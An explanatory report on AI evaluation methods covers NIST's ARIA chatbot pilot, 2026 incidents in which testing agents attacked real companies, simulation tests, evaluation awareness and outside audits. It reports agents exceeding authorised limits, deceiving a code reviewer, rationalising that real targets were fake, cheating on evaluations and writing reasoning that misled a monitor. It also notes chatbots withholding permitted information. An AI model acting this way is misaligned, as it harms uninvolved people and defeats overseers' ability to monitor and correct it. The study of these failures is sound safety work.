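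The applications went through three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer sent 16 fixed prompts across the three tasks. In red teaming, between December 2024 and January 2025, 51 people tried to make the chatbots break their rules. In field testing, 19 people used the chatbots to plan a meal or a trip, or to find out about a TV series, and stopped when they had what they needed.

NIST defined a broken rule more broadly than most red teams do. A TV chatbot broke its rules if it revealed a spoiler or withheld information it was allowed to give, so a chatbot that refused every request would score badly.

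### How NIST scored the chatbots

Seven annotators read 508 conversations and answered set questions about them, such as whether the information was out of date. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a greater risk that the chatbot is unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the answers. For red teaming, NIST averaged the annotators' scores and the users' scores separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages. For field testing, it did the same but used the median of the users' scores (the middle value when they are put in order) instead of the average. Model testing had no users, so its score came from annotators alone. For example, the meal planner's model testing scores on the five questions were 9.00,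 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. The chatbot's overall score is the worst of its three test scores.

The published results cover three chatbots, each on a different task.

| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (worst of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

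NIST warns against ranking the chatbots, because they did different tasks and the scores have no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on NIST's choice to use the worst of the three test scores. With an average, the meal planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30.

### Where the tests disagreed

The travel chatbot scored worst in red teaming, the television chatbot in field testing and the meal chatbot in model testing. A developer who relied on red teaming alone would have seen fairly similar scores for all three, between 2.88 and 3.55, and missed the worst scores for the television and meal chatbots.

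Part of this disagreement arises because the tests used different questions. Annotators answered five questions in all three kinds of test, but red teaming and field testing included several others. Averaging the scores for only the five shared questions, taken from the full report by NIST (2025), reduces the disagreement.

| Average of the five shared questions | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
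|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

On these questions, all three chatbots did worse under attack than in ordinary use. The differences were modest, and with so few testers, some could be due to chance.

The television chatbot's poor result in field testing came mostly from users' ratings. Users scored it 5.00, the middle of the scale, for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, so the median of their five scores was 5.00. If NIST had used the average instead of the median, the field-testing score would have been 3.46 rather than 4.29, slightly better than the 3.55 for red teaming. Users gave the chatbot a perfect 0.0 on whether it had revealed spoilers, but annotators who read the field-test conversations scored it 3.26 for broken rules.

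The users may not have overlooked spoilers. The questionnaire asked them only whether the chatbot had given spoilers away, while the annotators also counted harmless information that it had withheld. An overly guarded chatbot would produce this pattern, with no spoilers, incomplete answers and lukewarm users. The published scores do not separate the two kinds of violation, so this explanation is a guess.

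The meal planner did far worse on fixed prompts than with real people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the chatbot may handle automated single prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

Users did miss some problems, or at least minded them less. In field testing they gave the meal planner 2.03, while annotators gave it 3.56. But this difference between users and annotators cannot explain most of the gap. On a question about basic functioning, annotators scored the chatbot 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing, so the conversations must have been very different.

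The prompts were unusual. All but one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, each with a new condition: for vegetarians, for under $50, for someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease, and even "the more raw, the better". Still, someone with a nut allergy might well ask for a recipe, and the 19 field testers may not have included anyone whose needs would have exposed the fault. Greenberg and colleagues also point out that the high scores came from small samples.

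Even spoilers were hard to judge. Annotators recorded 741 answers on whether a chatbot had broken a rule in one of the three tasks, and they could not decide in 111 of them (15%). When they did decide, they found a violation 29% of the time, compared with 18% in a smaller set of judgements that NIST had calibrated. The two sets may cover different conversations, but Friedler and colleagues' warning about contested outcomes evidently applies to spoilers as well as to fairness.

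### What field testing adds

Field testing can show how often a failure happens and to whom, if the testers resemble the people who will use the product. NIST expected field tests to show what people encounter and whether it helps or harms them.

Field testing also reveals problems that nobody would report as an attack. Users of the television chatbot were dissatisfied with incomplete answers, which would not have mattered to a red teamer trying to extract a spoiler.

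NIST's questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were, after the conversation, to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the series. Someone who would never cook a bad recipe is in less danger from it than someone who trusts the chatbot. But a stated intention is weaker evidence than a choice, and NIST did not check what testers went on to do. The pilot also had no comparison group without AI, so it could not measure uplift.

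The pilot only partly tested ordinary use. Field testers could talk about anything in a warm-up session, but NIST then assigned them the three tasks. They also knew researchers would read their conversations, which may have discouraged them from asking about anything private.

A chatbot's score on a substitute task, such as guarding spoilers, may also reveal little about how it protects dangerous information, because developers guard some subjects far more heavily than others, as AISI's tests showed. However, NIST could safely ask volunteers to extract spoilers, and it can publish the results without helping criminals.

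Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, propose doing both field testing and red teaming in the setting where an organisation will use the system. This would make the tasks more realistic but the results harder to apply elsewhere. NIST seems to be moving towards letting others adapt its method. An official told GovCIO Media (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that agencies and industries would be able to adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. NIST does not intend ARIA to certify products as safe.

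### What field testing misses

Field testing, like a small benchmark, is poor at finding rare harms because it covers too few cases. Even if all 19 field testers had a good experience, the true rate of bad experiences could be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

The people most at risk may also be missing from the sample. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A field test would need about 2,000 typical users to have a 95% chance of including even one such person. Testers could include more by deliberately recruiting people in crisis, but that would raise an ethical problem.

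Malicious users are even harder to observe. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer for a government study, and a volunteer with ordinary aims has no reason to spend hours getting past refusals as GAO's investigators did. A larger field test would not help much, because malicious users would still stay away. To study their behavior before release, a red team has to play their part.

A single session also cannot show harms that build up slowly, such as those from a sycophantic model. Field testers can report only what happens to them. A host who asks a chatbot for a barbecue menu may be happy with the answer even if it is unsafe for a guest with a nut allergy, who is not surveyed.

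## When AI agents are tested in simulated attacks

In 2026, AI agents meant to attack practice computer networks acted against real people and companies instead. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Anthropic found four incidents involving its own models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers, including AISI, disclosed further cases on 4 August.

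Someone testing a chatbot can ask a question and read the answer. An agent takes actions, so its testers have to give it something to act on, such as a network to break into or people to write to. Using real targets can do harm, but if the targets are simulated, the testers have to work out whether the agent would behave the same way in the real world.

### Practice attacks on real targets

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

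AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing contributions, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

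Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

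The incidents Anthropic found in its own records did more damage. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

| Model | What happened to real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems installed a malicious software package, and the model entered a security company's database |
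| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account |
| An internal research model | The model entered one outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model took control of an outside system and read one person's private information |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own exercise impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but another configuration mistake kept the session running.

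Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Closing the open connection is therefore not enough, because a model that reasons this way could also cause trouble in a customer's system, although Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use.

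Anthropic's pre-release tests had given little warning. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much easier to work with, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake. Its staff had preferred the version that turned out to be worse, whereas before the GPT-4o update some of OpenAI's staff had sensed a problem that the metrics missed.

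### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

AISI wanted to find out, without putting anyone at risk, whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave the same way. Before the model's release in September 2026, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the agent's entire surroundings. Astra's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off because AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

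UK AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on a simulated project outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

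AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. The number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). Some of the drop may be luck if AISI chose the scenarios using those same 50 runs, because scenarios with unusually many attacks would tend to have fewer the next time. But luck is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so clear instructions evidently help a great deal. With only 49 runs, the remaining rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

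Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. The test always sent the same automated reply, which told the model to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as permission. A real supervisor might have said no, so the test probably overstates how often Astra would attack when someone is available to answer. The test is more informative about agents that work unattended.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI, however, found full attacks more than four times as often with Astra as with Sol. Both results could be right if the two organisations tested different situations. In one of Anthropic's simulations, for example, Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs. In another, it never tried to break out of its test environment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6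 tried in 70% of runs. A developer could make either model look safer by choosing which simulation to publish.

### A network that one model could not break

AISI also uses simulations to measure what agents can do. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

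Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in without human help.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
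| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news reports compared this with the five months people had spent on the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test. The comparison doesn't show how long a skilled human attacker would have needed to pass it.

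In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, failed every attempt to break into a network that later models broke into every time. If AISI had used only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have missed the way in. By Kaur's reasoning about weak red teams, the owner of a similar network would therefore learn almost nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also weak evidence about that model's limits. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. Results also depend on the target. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, which followed many standard defensive practices, in all 11 attempts. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

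Part of this difference may come from a setup error in AISI's test, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have entered from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

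The network also had no team watching for intruders and responding to them, only automated security controls. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and finding software flaws, but they scored almost the same in Irregular's tests of evasion, at 52% and 51%. The gap between the two models might therefore be smaller on a network with active defenders.

The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off. Under these conditions, 12 successes in 12 independent runs would imply, at 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network.

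### When a model recognises a test

Results from a simulation may depend on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model will behave better while someone is watching. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave outside the test. In a simulated attack, a model may also attack more readily if it concludes that its victims are fake.

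Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, but they can look for signs of it. The simplest method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI, for example, looks for "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down.

Researchers can also question the model, but its answers depend on the wording. When Anthropic asked the model in the Opus 4.7 incident whether it had permission to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it had none. Anthropic also examined the models' internal calculations, which gave only weak evidence about what the models had recognised.

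Changing the evidence the model sees is a better test because it shows whether the model's behaviour changes too. Anthropic took the record of the Opus 4.7 incident, added new information and let the model continue from that point.

| Information added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 went on to use the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
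| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more proof made little difference. What mattered was whether it had permission.

Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made the evidence of a real target clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the best causal evidence from these incidents that a model's behavior depends on whether it believes the target is real, but it also shows that the model could disregard a lot of evidence that the target was real.

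The model may have been looking for an excuse to continue. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same computer outputs one at a time, without the task history. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from simulations of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

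Anthropic also built a simulated exercise based on the incidents, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, it wrote that everything around it was simulated. In the rest, it wrote that the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both were real. This strong correlation is hard to interpret. The simulation exaggerates the danger if the model attacked because it concluded that the setting was fake, but may represent the danger fairly if the model would have attacked anyway and wrote this only as a justification.

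A model's stated reasons can also mislead the people and programs that check its behaviour. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model had described the setting as simulated in its reasoning. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

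### Realistic tests and sealed ones

A test on the open internet contains few clues that it is artificial and can reveal problems that a simulation would miss, but it can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's models encountered by accident an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested them on that combination.

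A sealed simulation is safer but easier to recognise. The three sets of tests that AISI ran in 2026 show the range of choices.

| Test | What the agent acted on | Risk to outsiders | Main doubt about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July cyber ranges | A simulated network with open internet access | Agents targeted real people | Faulty prompts and linked runs distort the rates |
| GPT-6 Astra simulations | Surroundings generated by language models | None | Astra may have recognised the simulation |
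| Zero Energy | A purpose-built network with no internet access | Much lower, because the network was offline | Real networks have users and active defenders |

An agent can recognise a test even in an isolated environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. Language models that play people can also write in a recognisably artificial way. Because developers train models largely in simulations, Anthropic suspects that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. That assumption would usually be correct during training, but it was wrong in the Mythos 5 incident.

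After the July incident, AISI decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and that monitoring must be able to stop an agent during a test. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI plans to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations, and Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

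These measures reduce the danger but do not remove the trade-off, because each restriction may also be a clue. Testing is also meant to find problems before a model can hurt anyone, and these measures come late for that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testers should start earlier. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as a risk during development as well as after release.

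### What evaluators can still trust

Evaluators have good reason to trust a demonstration of ability, because recognising Zero Energy as a test would not give a model the skill to break into it. But a model could cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so testers need to check how the model achieved each success. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, run out of time or held back.

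Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has written that nothing is real. The Mythos 5 incident supports this recommendation, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks its victims are fake is dangerous if it can mistake real victims for fake ones.

The exact rate of bad behaviour is less reliable. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's incident and did something severely harmful in 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulation. The two figures are based on different definitions, and Anthropic's simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also built the simulation after the incidents, so reproducing them doesn't show that it could have predicted them.

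Comparisons made under the same conditions are more reliable, particularly when different methods agree. Explicit limits greatly reduced attacks by GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations and by Opus 4.7 when Anthropic replayed a real incident. That is good evidence that developers and customers should tell agents exactly what is out of bounds, though neither test shows how many attacks would remain in ordinary use.

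Good behaviour in a simulation is the hardest result to interpret. In the exercise where Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in only 31% and 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

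Testers can check whether a simulation can expose a bad model. Anthropic did this with a simplified version of the Hugging Face breach. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A model that attacked that often would have less than a 1% chance of not attacking in ten independent runs, so a clean result is good evidence against a fault of that kind. It does much less to rule out a model that attacks rarely, or one that recognises the simulation and therefore does not attack.

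## What happens to outside findings: 211 adverse results and the move to audits

Outside testers found many of the faults described so far, but they cannot repair a company's model. They depend on the developer for access and then for a decision to fix what they report. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Casper, Singh and two colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes. For 86% of the serious findings they examined, they found no adequate response that the company had made public and credited to the evaluation.

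### What an outsider can add

A developer that tests its own model also profits from releasing it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI argued that outsiders without this conflict of interest can check a company's claims and choose for themselves which risks to study. Outsiders may also know things the company doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the developers' view, notes that a company may lack the data or expertise to test highly specialised or classified subjects properly.

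Outsiders also study harms that developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 248 outside sources with 186 reports that developers issued with their models. It found that the developers' reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial.

Developers do fix some of the problems that outsiders find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems before release that developers then fixed.

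People use "third-party" for very different arrangements. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes contracted testing from independent testing. GAO's covert test was independent, since the companies did not know about it. OpenAI usually uses "third-party assessors" to mean organisations that have signed a contract with it.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations kept appearing in the rest, and some received money from developers they were helping to evaluate.

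### What testers get from a developer

OpenAI described three kinds of outside work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some organisations test an early version of a model with their own methods, others review OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and rate how much it helps.

OpenAI used a review of methods to check its tests of how dangerous gpt-oss, an open-weight model, could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat those tests, so reviewers examined OpenAI's approach and results instead. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

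Contracted testers can see much more than GAO or FAR.AI could. Those working on biology and computer security received versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's written reasoning.

In return, testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI published require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, though some decline payment.

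The approval clause could affect what the public learns even if OpenAI never refuses a request, because a tester who hopes to work on the next model has a reason to soften criticism.

Other developers keep control in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's outside testers handed over their data and analyses, and that the company's own experts then rated how severe the harmful outputs were. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, so readers cannot judge how competent or independent they were.

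Developers give practical reasons for limiting access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outsider who wants to repeat a company's test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Sharing these can expose trade secrets, and detailed descriptions of safeguards can help people defeat them. The forum adds that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. These obstacles are real, and a leaked model would be a safety problem, but the company usually decides when they justify refusing access.

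Testers also need time. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and a report, while expert red teaming or a trial with human participants could take several weeks. A developer that shares a model two weeks before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests.

Even a well-equipped tester may be unable to check the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

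### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who can only send requests to a model can't find out whether the developer properly supervises its own agents. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during internal testing, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR had already tried this on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not run the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they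 had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before its assessors have a substantive conversation with an employee outside an approved list.

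OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Being able to ask is useful, but assessors may not know whom to ask for until someone who isn't on the list tells them about a problem.

OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay benefits the public less when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because no attacker could exploit that.

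Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund a lot of AI safety work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps these ties: billionaires who invested in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

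Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, under which a conflict of interest matters if a reasonable outsider who knew about it would trust an assessment materially less. The ties matter by that standard, even though Bak-Coleman doesn't show that they have changed any finding. Evaluators could also be biased in the other direction, because alarming results attract press coverage, which Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* gives them an incentive to look for such results. Leicht suggests separating the organisations that run tests from those that campaign for laws requiring tests.

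### How the Belfer researchers counted

Casper, Singh and their colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on leading models between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in steps.

| Category | What it includes | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | Every distinct finding about a frontier model | 1,120 |
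| Adverse findings | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may show a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Significant risks | Adverse findings that met criteria set in advance | 179 |
| No adequate public response | Significant risks with no specific, proportionate response on public record | 154 |

The 86% is 154 out of 179. It does not mean that companies ignored 86% of all outside research, because more than four-fifths of the original findings were not adverse by the researchers' definition. The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant.

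A response counted only if the company had documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. Twenty-five of the 179 findings received such a response.

Suppose a university reports that a chatbot helps users commit a particular kind of fraud, and the company adds a filter to stop it. The researchers would count the filter as a response if the company announced it and credited the university, but not if the company added it without telling anyone. They also would not count a general statement that the company had improved its protection against fraud. The four companies' replies to GAO, as GAO summarised them, were mostly general statements of this kind, though GAO's report came out too late for the study.

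A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a company did nothing. The company may have kept quiet to avoid helping attackers or admitting fault. Its own staff may have found the problem first, or it may have replaced the model. If companies secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, they dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they fixed none of the 154, the share is 14%. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

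The sample also leaves out findings that never became public. Some may be problems that a developer fixed before release after a confidential warning, and counting them would make companies look better. Others may be damaging results that a tester was not allowed to publish.

The study is much stronger evidence about accountability. A customer who reads about a dangerous flaw usually has to test for it again to find out whether it still exists, and other developers cannot learn from a repair that nobody describes.

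The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. For example, a duty to answer each serious finding in writing would help show whether a problem was fixed quietly or the report was ignored.

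Casper also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which both call for deeper outside scrutiny. That is a reason to read the recommendations with some care, but it doesn't affect the count, which others can check against public documents.

### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have access to information that the company doesn't publish.

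The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Much of the evidence would come from outside the model. Auditors could inspect training processes and computer security, read records of decisions, see how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff.

This wider view would suit several of the failures described in earlier sections, including two that a red team would have missed if it only sent prompts to the model. Before the GPT-4o update, an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and asked who had the authority to delay a launch. An auditor inspecting the exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies might have found the open internet connection.

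Audits vary in thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's results.

| Level | How far auditors rely on the company | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | Best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
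| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust and examine the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level would rule out the company having seriously misled its auditors. A good result at AAL-1 or AAL-2 still depends partly on the company's honesty, and readers could trust an audit report too much if it doesn't state its level.

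Audits would also expire, because a company can change its model or filters within days. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. They would review slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, use automated checks for things that change quickly, and return after a serious incident or a major release.

In 2024 AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. According to Krywko's September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, testing has improved since then, but there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. An audit can avoid part of this difficulty by establishing that a company runs the tests and safeguards it claims to run, though it is harder to establish whether they are good enough.

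Several of the 48 people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have a stake in the proposal, but they also know from experience what testers currently cannot see.

### Building a safety case

To judge the evidence as a whole, an auditor can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers make similar arguments for other dangerous technologies.

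Suppose a developer claims that releasing its chatbot will not substantially increase the risk of a novice making a biological weapon. It might support this with four narrower claims, each needing a different method.

| Narrower claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model gives novices little extra help | A controlled trial |
| The safeguards stop most people who look for such help | Red teaming that measures the effort needed for a bypass |
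| The company notices and stops those who get through | Monitoring of real use, tested with staged attacks |
| The company runs these safeguards as described and responds to alarms | An audit |

The developer doesn't need every claim to be equally strong. If a trial found that the model helped novices a great deal, the argument would have to rest on the safeguards and monitoring, and the developer would need better evidence for both. For an open-weight model, the developer could hardly rely on either, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it.

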